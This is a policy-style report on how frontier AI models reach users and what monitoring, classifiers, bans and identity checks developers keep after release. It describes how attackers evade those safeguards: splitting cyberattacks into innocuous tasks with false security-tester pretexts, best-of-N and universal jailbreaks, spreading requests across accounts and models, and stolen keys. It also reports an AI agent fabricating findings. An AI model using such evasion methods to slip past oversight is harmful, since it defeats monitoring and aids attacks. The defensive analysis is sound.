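# Distribution Channels for Frontier AI Models and the Developer's Control After Release

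## The channels and what each one hands over

A distribution channel is the route by which an AI model reaches the people who use it. The best-known is a chatbot on a web page. A model can also be built into a code editor or an office suite, run on a cloud platform that rents it to businesses, or be posted in a public archive as files that anyone can download. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, reach users by all of these routes, and a single model is often available through several. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), people could get Meta's Llama models in early 2025 from Meta's own websites, from the download sites Hugging Face and Kaggle, and from partner companies.

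The distribution channel matters most when something goes wrong after release, such as criminals finding a use for the model that its developer did not foresee. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look at the traffic, close accounts, give everybody a corrected version, or switch the model off. A developer that has published the model's files can do almost none of this, because other people have copies. This can be an advantage for users, since nobody can take a downloaded model away from them or read what they type into it.

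### Weights, hosting and APIs

A language model consists mostly of its weights, which *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) defines as the numeric values that specify how an input turns into an output. To answer a question, software converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for each possible next "token" (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

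Training, the process that finds good values for the weights, is expensive. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts. The weights contain what the model learned in training, including its tendency to refuse some requests. Someone with the weights and the much smaller amount of code that describes the model's structure and does the arithmetic has a working model and can train it further.

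Running a model requires enough memory to hold its weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI data centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum at eleven H100s, or twelve with room for the longest inputs the model accepts. Storing each weight less precisely, in one byte, reduces the number to eight.

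Few people own such a machine, so most use a hosted model, which runs on servers that the developer or its contractor controls. "Hosting" means operating the machine on which the model runs. Solaiman and colleagues call it local hosting when users run the model on their own hardware, and managed hosting when another organisation manages and pays for the machines. Their term "self-hosting" covers local hosting and cases where users install the model themselves on rented cloud machines.

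Customers usually reach a hosted model through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends text over the internet with a key that identifies the customer's account, and the server runs the model on the text and sends back the answer. The weights never leave the server. A chatbot page works in much the same way, except that the developer has also written the program that users interact with. Because every request passes through the host's machines, the host can screen both the request and the answer.

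### The EU's list of channels

The term "distribution channels" has an official use in the European Union. It heads an entry in the *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025). Developers can sign the code as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In this entry the developer lists every method by which the model has become available on the EU market. The examples in the form are:

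- enterprise or subscription access through existing software suites, or through products made for a particular enterprise;
- public or subscription access through an API;
- access through integrated development environments (the editors in which programmers write and test code);
- applications for a specific device, or its firmware, the software that a manufacturer builds into the device;
- open-source repositories, the sites from which people download models.

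For each method the developer also states the level of access, for instance "weights-level access" or "black-box access", where black-box means that users get the model's answers but can't see its internals. The EU's AI Office and national authorities receive this information only on request and must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model get a separate list of the channels open to them, with no field for the access level. The form therefore provides good terms for describing access, but it doesn't create a public register.

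The form's examples leave some routes implicit. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) on when a model counts as "placed on the market" name several of them outright: a cloud computing service, a copy on a customer's own infrastructure, a software library, even a physical copy. (The Commission needs such a list because legal duties attach to that moment.)

A channel is the route by which a user reaches a model, and the same channel can provide different levels of access, which is why the form has the second field. For example, a code editor that completes functions may use a hosted model or an open-weight model that the programmer has downloaded. With a hosted model, the editor sends the surrounding code to the host, which can cut the programmer off, and the suggestions stop if the connection drops. With a downloaded model, the editor passes the same code to a program on the programmer's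 laptop, and no outside company need ever learn that the programmer is using the model. The two set-ups may look identical on screen, and both are "access through an integrated development environment".

A smaller entry in the form, on proving that a model is authentic, also differs for files and services. A developer that releases files can give a secure hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the file to check that nobody has altered it. For a service, the form's example is a web address. Users can check which address they are connected to, but that doesn't establish which model is producing the responses, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that the model behind an interface can change without notice.

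### Levels of access

Public argument tends to treat models as either open or closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the pair with six steps, based on how developers had released their systems between 2018 and 2022:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not even know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen was an example.
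2. Gradual or staged: the developer opens the system over a period of time, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-2 in 2019.
3. Hosted: people use the model through a ready-made interface, such as the image generator Midjourney, and can do little beyond what the interface offers.
4. Cloud-based or API: other software can send requests, and the developer may add functions such as fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples.
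5. Downloadable: users get the weights, while the developer keeps back other parts, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: weights, data, code and documentation are all public.

Further down the list, outside research and audits become easier and controlling risks becomes harder. Solaiman uses "hosted" only for models offered through a ready-made interface, although a model behind an API is also hosted in the ordinary sense, since it runs on somebody's servers. Step 2 is more a schedule than a level of access, because a staged release may begin with an API and end with a download.

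At any of these steps, the developer can also choose to gate access, admitting only people it has approved. Gating works fairly well for a hosted model, since the developer can revoke access. Solaiman calls it unreliable for downloads, because approved users can pass the files on. This happened to Meta in early 2023, when it offered the first LLaMA model to researchers case by case. Brammer recounts that the weights leaked online one week after Meta began taking requests. Brammer's scale therefore gives gated and non-gated downloads separate levels.

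The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven sharing options in a table. The table no longer includes staged release, and it gives fine-tuning through an API its own row, with GPT-5 as the example. Fine-tuning merits a separate row because it lets customers change a model's behaviour without holding the weights. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a version of the model on them, and the customer then sends requests to that version. This can weaken the model's safeguards, sometimes without any bad intent, as Solaiman and colleagues note. However, the developer can still inspect or delete the altered version. The European Commission faces the same kind of case when it has to decide who has modified a model, and it names control over the weights as a factor that may be important.

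The remaining difference is at the open end, where the table has three rows: weights only (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1); weights, data and code under a licence that restricts use; and everything without restrictions. BLOOM, a multilingual model that over a thousand researchers built in public, is one of Solaiman's examples of a fully open system, but the 2026 table uses it as the example for the second of these rows because its licence restricts use. Solaiman's classification is based on how many components are public, while the table's is based on the permissions that come with them.

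### Open-weight and open source

BLOOM's position may help explain why "open-weight" and "open source" are different terms. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) notes that in everyday talk about AI, "open source" covers both models with only some components available for anyone to download and models whose every component is public. In software, the term has the stricter meaning that people can read a program's source code and that the licence lets them use, change and share it with few conditions.

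Most models that people call open source fall short of this in two ways. First, developers that publish a model's weights usually keep the training data and training code, so users can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. Second, the licences are too restrictive. Meta releases its Llama models under restrictive terms and with code for running them but not the training code, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not count them as open source. According to Brammer, Llama 2's terms include a separate licence for companies with more than 700 million users and a ban on using the model to train other models.

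EU law defines openness slightly differently. For certain exemptions in the AI Act, the European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A clause that limits use to research, or one that takes effect above a certain number of users, disqualifies the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage, but need not publish the training data. A model could therefore meet the Commission's requirements and still be only "open-weight" to someone who expects data and code.

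Licence terms and the release of data and code have limited effect on the developer's control after release. A restrictive licence gives the developer grounds to sue someone who breaches it, but doesn't let the developer see who is running the model or stop it from running. The developer loses those abilities when it releases the weights, whether or not it also releases the data and code.

### Four means of control

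Developers have roughly four ways to act on a model after release. They can monitor what people ask and what the model answers to notice misuse. They can restrict who can use it, how much and for what. They can repair it by changing the model or the filters around it for every user. And they can withdraw it, for one account or for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives a very similar list in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and adds that developers permanently give up these options when they release a model openly.

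The table shows who can usually do these things in each channel. Contracts can change the details, especially for cloud platforms and private installations.

| Channel | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Who can change the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chatbot or API | The developer, or a company that runs servers for it | The developer | The developer; customers within limits, if there is a fine-tuning service | The developer, for one account or for all |
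| Another company's cloud platform | Usually the cloud company, on its servers | The cloud company; the developer only if the contract provides for it | The developer makes new versions and the cloud company installs them | The cloud company; the developer as far as the contract allows |
| Customer's own infrastructure | The customer | The customer | The customer, unless the files are locked; the developer can supply updates | The customer; the developer can end the licence |
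| Software suite or code editor that calls a hosted model | The model's host | The host, and often the maker of the suite or editor | The developer; the maker can also switch to another model | The host or the maker |
| Code editor with local weights | The programmer | The programmer, unless the editor reports back | The programmer | The programmer |
| Application or firmware with the weights on the device | The device's owner, though the maker may have locked the files | The user, unless the application reports back | The maker, through updates | The maker, if an update reaches the device; the owner |
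| Open repository | Everyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone with a copy | For an existing copy, only whoever runs it; the repository can end new downloads |
| Inference host that sells access to an open-weight model | The inference host | The inference host | The inference host | The inference host, for its own customers |

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, as in the last row. That company can keep logs and close accounts just as the developer of a closed model can. Control passes to the host, which may have had no part in making the model, and a customer who dislikes its rules can switch to another host or download the weights.

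The rows where the developer keeps the weights are accurate only if the weights stay secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it also reports research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A developer would have no more control over a stolen copy than over one downloaded from a repository, and the stolen model might be one the developer had judged too dangerous to publish.

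Each of the developer's powers also has a downside for users. Monitoring lets a company read confidential material, and the power to repair or withdraw a model means that a product built on it can stop working when the supplier changes or retires it. AISI says that some of its safety research requires access to open weights, and it lists private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks and a base that no provider can alter among their benefits. These benefits come from the same openness that makes misuse hard to stop, so a developer can't easily provide them without that risk.

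### Available and usable

The table records who is allowed to use a model and who could in principle use it, but whether people do use it also depends on money, equipment and skill. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which makes it usable in practice. They divide access into resourcing (hardware and running costs), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill a user needs) and utility (whether the model does what the user wants, for instance in the user's language).

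Their figures for Llama 3.1 405B show how wide the gap can be. Anyone could download the model, but running the full version took twelve H100 processors, which cost about $300,000 at roughly $25,000 each, before servers and electricity. Other companies sold access to the same model through their APIs at $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens, so the price of the processors alone would have bought nearly 19 billion output tokens. In practice, nearly everyone could use this open-weight model only through a hosted service. Far more people, including those with bad intentions and no technical skill, could use a closed chatbot with a free tier and a simple text box.

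The cost of hardware keeps casual users from running large open-weight models unsupervised, but it is an unreliable safeguard because the developer doesn't set it and can't raise it in response to misuse. People can reduce the cost by renting machines by the hour, compressing the weights with some loss of quality, or using a distilled version, which is a small model trained to imitate a large one. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has distilled versions with 8 billion weights that run on a personal computer. Prices for hosted open-weight models have also become very low. Using the developers' advertised rates in mid-2026, AISI estimated that a simulated cyberattack exercise using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The two open-weight models did not get as far through the exercise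 as Claude did.

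## Hosted APIs: screening, monitoring and account control

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Revenue from the API would help pay for its research. The models were expensive and difficult to run, so an API would make them accessible to smaller businesses. And OpenAI could narrow or end access later if it found unforeseen misuse.

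At first, OpenAI admitted only approved customers to its API, and each application had to pass a review before it went live. Reviewers asked who the end users were, how the customer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended the application was. OpenAI considered an application especially easy to misuse if it could produce any amount of text from any prompt.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes a general argument for this practice. A developer that only decides which information to publish faces a bad choice, because anyone who knows enough to use the model well also knows enough to misuse it. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose answers were often offensive. Its developers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users therefore got no output unless they found substitute code online, in which case they had the working chatbot.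 Hosting avoids this choice because the developer can let people use the model without giving them a file they can copy and inspect.

Shevlane calls such an arrangement "structured access." It needs use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, so that users can't escape the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version. A developer can try to enforce both kinds of control on a user's own machine, for example by encrypting the weights, but Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle.

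Structured access also concentrates power in the company that runs the model. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He adds that open release gives each user the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it, and that the people who gain most from a freely available tool are often those who already have power. The first reply depends on somebody outside the company setting the rules, but in 2020 OpenAI wrote the rules, judged the applications and collected the revenue. The second is a fair point about collective decisions, but it doesn't help a user who has reason to distrust the supplier.

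### The path of a request

Suppose a program sends a hosted model a question about how a certain pesticide damages nerves. A student, a farmer or a poisoner could have written the question. Companies differ in the details, but the request will usually go through most of the following checks.

The server first reads the key sent with the request and looks up the account. The developer may learn an email address, a means of payment, an approximate location and any earlier violations, and it can reject the request. OpenAI (2025), for example, banned a cluster of accounts after finding that one of the email addresses used to register them had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. But users can lie about who they are, and if the request comes from an application built on the API, the account belongs to the company that made it, so the developer may know nothing about the person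 who typed the question.

A rate limit caps how much an account can send in a given time. It makes bulk misuse slower and more expensive, and it alerts the developer to unusual volume. It does not stop a single harmful question, and a user with many accounts can spread the traffic among them.

Next, an input classifier screens the question before the model answers. OpenAI's safeguards for biology, for instance, begin with a fast classifier that only determines whether the content concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines what the first one selects. For uploaded images, the host can compare fingerprints with those of known illegal material. Anthropic does this on its own services, and the method accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports it made to the US clearing house for child-abuse material in the first half of 2026. Fingerprints work well for images that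 somebody has already identified, but there is no such list for questions about pesticides, so the classifier has to estimate from the wording whether the request is dangerous.

The model itself may refuse, because its training includes examples of requests to decline. This safeguard depends on what the user tells the model, and users can invent a legitimate-sounding reason for asking.

If the model does answer, an output classifier screens the text as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. The answer is often more informative than the question because it shows what the user would have received. But an answer in coded language can look innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

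The host can then log the exchange, as far as its contract with the customer allows. Logs let investigators connect requests that reveal little on their own. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had also asked it to edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

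Later review may begin with an automated flag or an outside tip. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as starting points. Investigators at Anthropic work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case that began with a lead from WhatsApp, in which a Cambodia-based operation was using ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. The need for outside leads suggests that a host's own screening misses some organised abuse.

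The developer can warn a user, suspend the account or ban it. Anthropic lets banned users appeal. A ban blocks further requests from that account, but the user keeps the answers already received and might open another account the same day.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Harmful requests are probably a tiny share of all traffic, so most flags from even a very good classifier can be wrong. In a hypothetical example, a host receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, which means only about 1 flag in 100 is right.

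In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is very small, this is roughly *bt*/*f*. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% therefore hardly increases the share of flags that are correct, while halving the false-flag rate nearly doubles it.

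If the host blocks every request the classifier flags, it rejects about 100,000 harmless ones a day. If people instead spend five minutes checking each flag, they need about 8,400 hours a day, which requires more than 1,000 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. A second automated stage helps with both problems. Suppose a slower, more accurate classifier examines only the flagged requests, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones.

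| Invented example, per day | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first classifier | 990 | about 100,000 | about 1% | 10 |
| After the second stage | about 941 | about 1,000 | about 48% | about 59 |

Twenty reviewers could now check every remaining flag. The computing needed is modest, since the more compute-intensive classifier runs on only 0.1% of the traffic. But the host misses almost six times as many harmful requests. The result also depends on the second classifier making different mistakes from the first. If both react to the word "pesticide", the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms and the gain will be much smaller.

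A host can also get better flags by looking at accounts instead of single requests. Suppose the 100 million requests come from 5 million accounts that send 20 each. If false flags are random, the chance that a harmless account collects three or more in a day is about 1 in 900,000, so this would happen to about six accounts. Someone who sends several harmful requests will usually collect three flags. In practice, false flags aren't random, and a toxicology lecturer might trigger the classifier every day. Even so, account logs give the host evidence that a classifier can't find in a single message.

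### What published tests of classifiers found

Anthropic has published detailed results for classifiers that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its first system refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, or about 19.

The newer system of Cunningham and colleagues has two stages. The first is a "linear probe", a simple calculation on the numbers that the guarded model produces internally while it writes. Because the model has to produce those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model of 27 billion weights, it takes an estimated 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate classifier model with 4 billion weights. Only whoever runs the model can attach such a probe, so customers who send text through an API can't build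 this safeguard themselves. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to err on different exchanges.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 in "shadow" mode, recording what the classifiers would have done. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The first stage can flag this much traffic because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

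The 0.05% is a share of all traffic and includes any requests that the system was right to stop, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Wrongful refusals can't exceed that share, which at the invented volume of 100 million requests a day would be 50,000. The drop from 0.38% probably overstates the progress, because when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. The computation required fell far more, to 3.5% of what the older design needed.

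Anthropic tested the system's resistance to attack by paying people to look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method of bypassing the safeguards that works on most dangerous questions in a field. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one such attack. No attack got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

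Testers of the older design had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, so finding only one is encouraging but could well be due to chance. Another reason for caution is that paid testers found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

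Attackers who disguise their requests also get worse answers from the model. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another. A jailbreak is less of a threat if the model can no longer do good chemistry, but the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance less.

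### Bans and disrupted operations

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to the 2025, January 2026 and later 2026 editions of its *System Trust and Reporting*. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase. More users, mass registration of fake accounts and stricter enforcement could each have contributed.

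Not all of these bans are for dangerous uses. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or for opening an account from a country it doesn't serve, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Serious cases seem to be far fewer. For a study of cyberattacks, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

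Appeals give some idea of how often Anthropic bans the wrong people. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024, about one in 24. The reversals are a small fraction of all bans, but most banned users never appeal, so the number of mistakes could be much higher. Anthropic decides the appeals itself, and critics of structured access worry about this lack of outside accountability.

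OpenAI mostly reports operations rather than accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a total of over 40 networks since February 2024. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI described two clusters of accounts that were likely from China. In August, it described a Russian cluster that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

Some influence operations have achieved a good deal before the developer banned their accounts. In October 2026, CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reported that OpenAI had banned accounts behind a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local staff apparently didn't know they were working for a Russian operation, and the campaign had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. A separate Iranian operation had placed nearly 100 articles with real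 news outlets under invented names since July 2025. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved.

These figures cover only the misuse the companies found. Nobody knows how much they missed, so a rising count could mean better detection, more abuse or both.

### The GTG-1002 espionage case

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

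The operators built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to separate instances of Claude. A task such as checking whether a password works looks like ordinary security testing. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

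The refusals trained into the model did not stop the campaign. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the campaign's peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any human could type. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began work on earlier detection.

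Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed. Detection came too late for the organisations that the group had already breached, but Anthropic could still use its logs to reconstruct the attack and warn the targets, and it could cut off the accounts. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer could have done none of this. The evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its monitoring works, though its admission that its product helped breach government agencies is unflattering.

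Similar automation has since spread among state spies, criminals and individuals acting alone, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer did. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and points to their stronger safeguards. The finding could mean that the safeguards work or that misuse went undetected.

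### Identity tiers

A security engineer and an attacker may both ask a model to find the weakness in a program, and the wording of the request can't show which of them is asking. GTG-1002's operators claimed to be security engineers. One response is to check identity outside the conversation and give different people different permissions. Shevlane proposed such tiers for different types of users, and OpenAI's trusted access for cyber work applies the idea to security professionals. The general public gets a model that refuses or restricts the more dangerous tasks, while people who pass additional checks get fewer restrictions.

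If very few users in an identity-verified tier intend harm, most flags on their work will be false alarms, and the host can reasonably relax its classifiers for them. It can then be stricter with everyone else without stopping verified defenders from doing their jobs. The host also knows whom to pursue if a verified user causes harm, which may deter some people.

Verification establishes who somebody is, and perhaps where they work, but not what they intend to do. An employee can misuse a privileged account, and such accounts are more valuable to thieves. Tiered access also favours people with recognised employers and documents over students, hobbyists and independent researchers, some of whom do useful security work. The host also has to collect more personal information, which a breach could expose.

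### False accounts, stolen keys and divided work

Account controls work only if losing an account hinders the user. *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the accounts behind that campaign used VPNs, which make traffic appear to come from somewhere else. In an earlier case, OpenAI (2025) concluded that a single Russian-speaking operator was managing several accounts through intermediary servers to develop malicious software. Using several accounts splits the evidence, so three suspicious requests that would have appeared together in one log can end up in three separate logs. Hosts can link the accounts through shared payment details or similar patterns of use, but careful operators will try to avoid leaving these traces.

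A stolen API key defeats the identity check because requests made with it appear to come from a genuine customer in good standing. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A sudden change in the account's requests may be the only sign of a theft. Once the host notices, it can cancel the key, but this also interrupts service for the customer who owns it.

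Misuse is even harder to detect when attackers divide the work among several companies' models. GTG-1002 spread its tasks over many sessions, but all of them ran on Claude, so Anthropic could eventually connect them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who misuse AI sometimes use different models at different stages, in which case each host sees only part of the operation. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they share what they find with other companies, but no company can see what an attacker does with an open-weight model on their own computer.

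### Copying a model through its answers

Users can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities without obtaining its weights. They send it many questions, save the answers and train another model on them. DeepSeek used this technique, called distillation, to make the small versions of R1. A distilled copy won't be exact and may be weaker, but it runs without the original host's classifiers, logs or bans.

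Licence terms often forbid using a model's outputs to train another model, as Meta's did for Llama 2. Shevlane suggested quotas as a technical defence, since copying a model takes many answers. But a quota low enough to prevent copying would also restrict large, legitimate customers, and a copier can use many accounts. The requests themselves may be ordinary questions about mathematics or programming, which a classifier trained to find dangerous content is unlikely to flag, so the host has to recognise copying from the pattern of traffic.

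Anthropic now treats copying a model by training on its answers as a form of misuse. Its September threat report listed "illicit distillation" among the seven areas of harm, alongside cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Illicit distillation was the only kind of misuse in the report that involved the Fable or Mythos-class models. The label "illicit" is Anthropic's, and the company has a commercial reason to object as well as a safety reason, because a successful copy can become a competing product. Anthropic says it banned the accounts in every case in the report. This stops further collection, but whoever has already saved the answers can still train on them.

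## Cloud platforms and private installations

Many businesses use closed models through a cloud provider, which often already stores their data, rather than through the developer's own API. Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry each offer models from several developers under the customer's existing account. The weights stay secret, and most of the screening, logging and account checks that protect a hosted API still take place, but the developer may no longer carry them out.

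Bedrock separates the developer almost completely from the model's use. When a developer delivers a model, Amazon Web Services (AWS) copies it into accounts that AWS staff run and the developer can't enter. According to AWS, developers therefore can't see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers. If GTG-1002 had run its espionage campaign through Bedrock, Anthropic would have had no logs to search, and the victims would have depended on AWS to detect the campaign.

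### Three platforms compared

The rules vary by model as well as by platform. The table is based mainly on AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, and Microsoft's privacy documentation for Foundry, all as of 2026.

| Platform and model | What the host stores | Who runs the abuse checks | What the developer receives | Who can block a customer |
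|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | AWS, with possible human review of flagged traffic | None of the stored text | AWS |
| Bedrock: OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS, by automated means | None of the stored text | AWS |
| Google Cloud: most Gemini models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google, with possible human review | Google is the developer | Google |
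| Google Cloud: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Google and Anthropic, with possible review by Google staff | The customer must agree to share the data with Anthropic | Google |
| Foundry: OpenAI's models | Samples of suspicious traffic, up to 30 days as of 2025 | Microsoft, with possible human review | Nothing | Microsoft |
| Foundry: Claude Fable 5 | All prompts and answers, 30 days | Anthropic | Anthropic processes the prompts itself | Anthropic; Microsoft through the Azure account |

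The 30-day figure for OpenAI's models on Foundry comes from a Microsoft employee's reply to a customer (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*) and may be out of date.

The two Foundry rows are the most surprising. When a customer uses a GPT model there, OpenAI can't see the prompts. When a customer uses Claude, Microsoft says that Anthropic operates the model and processes the data. Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes two versions of the Claude service, one on Microsoft's machines and one on Anthropic's. InfoQ (2026) reports that even with the version on Microsoft's machines, automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety team. It also quotes an anonymous Reddit comment by a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, had banned Claude through Foundry for this reason. This is only one comment, but the bank's concern is understandable.

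For most Gemini models, Google Cloud logs suspicious prompts only from customers on its standard online terms. Customers with a negotiated master agreement, presumably the larger ones, are exempt by default. Google logs every exchange with other developers' models that it designates "Advanced AI", which include Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra. To opt out, a customer needs approval from the model's developer.

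These arrangements change quickly. In an earlier version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, still online in early June 2026, AWS said that it stored no prompts or answers and that no human reviewed them, though it might share statistics from its classifiers with developers. In August, Google Cloud named only itself as running the automated investigation tools for Advanced AI, but by November it also named the models' developers.

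The main cause on the Claude side was Anthropic's decision to require 30 days of data retention by default for its most capable models, which it calls "covered models". The rule has applied since June 2026 on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes these policies as applying to a model wherever it is offered. A developer can thus use its contracts to impose monitoring on a cloud provider's customers. On Bedrock, however, Anthropic can't read the data AWS must keep, and only AWS can act on what the data reveals.

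### Zero data retention

Before June, many of Anthropic's business customers had agreements for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the host keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after responding. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* explains that customers there have to change several separate settings to get ZDR. Microsoft offers approved customers "modified abuse monitoring", which ends storage and human review of prompts.

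Refusals and real-time classifiers can continue, because they work on a single request. Microsoft's automated systems may also review prompts and answers in real time. If these systems find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can slow or suspend the account, or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

A host can also keep counting each account's flags without storing what anyone wrote. AWS used classifier statistics in roughly this way before it began storing text. But if an account has forty cyber flags, the host can't read the requests to find out whether it belongs to a criminal or to a university course on computer security. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

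The host also can't investigate past use. If a hospital reports a break-in two weeks after it happened, the host has no prompts to search, and it can't run an improved classifier on last week's traffic. Attacks split into pieces, like GTG-1002's, are a particular problem because the pieces may never be flagged and so never be added to the count.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives "best-of-N jailbreaking" as another example. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* were 1 in 200, a figure made up for illustration, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts would succeed is about 92%. A count of flags would expose an attacker who sent all 500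 from one account. If the attacker spread them evenly over 100 accounts, each would send only five, and the host would need to compare the texts to connect them.

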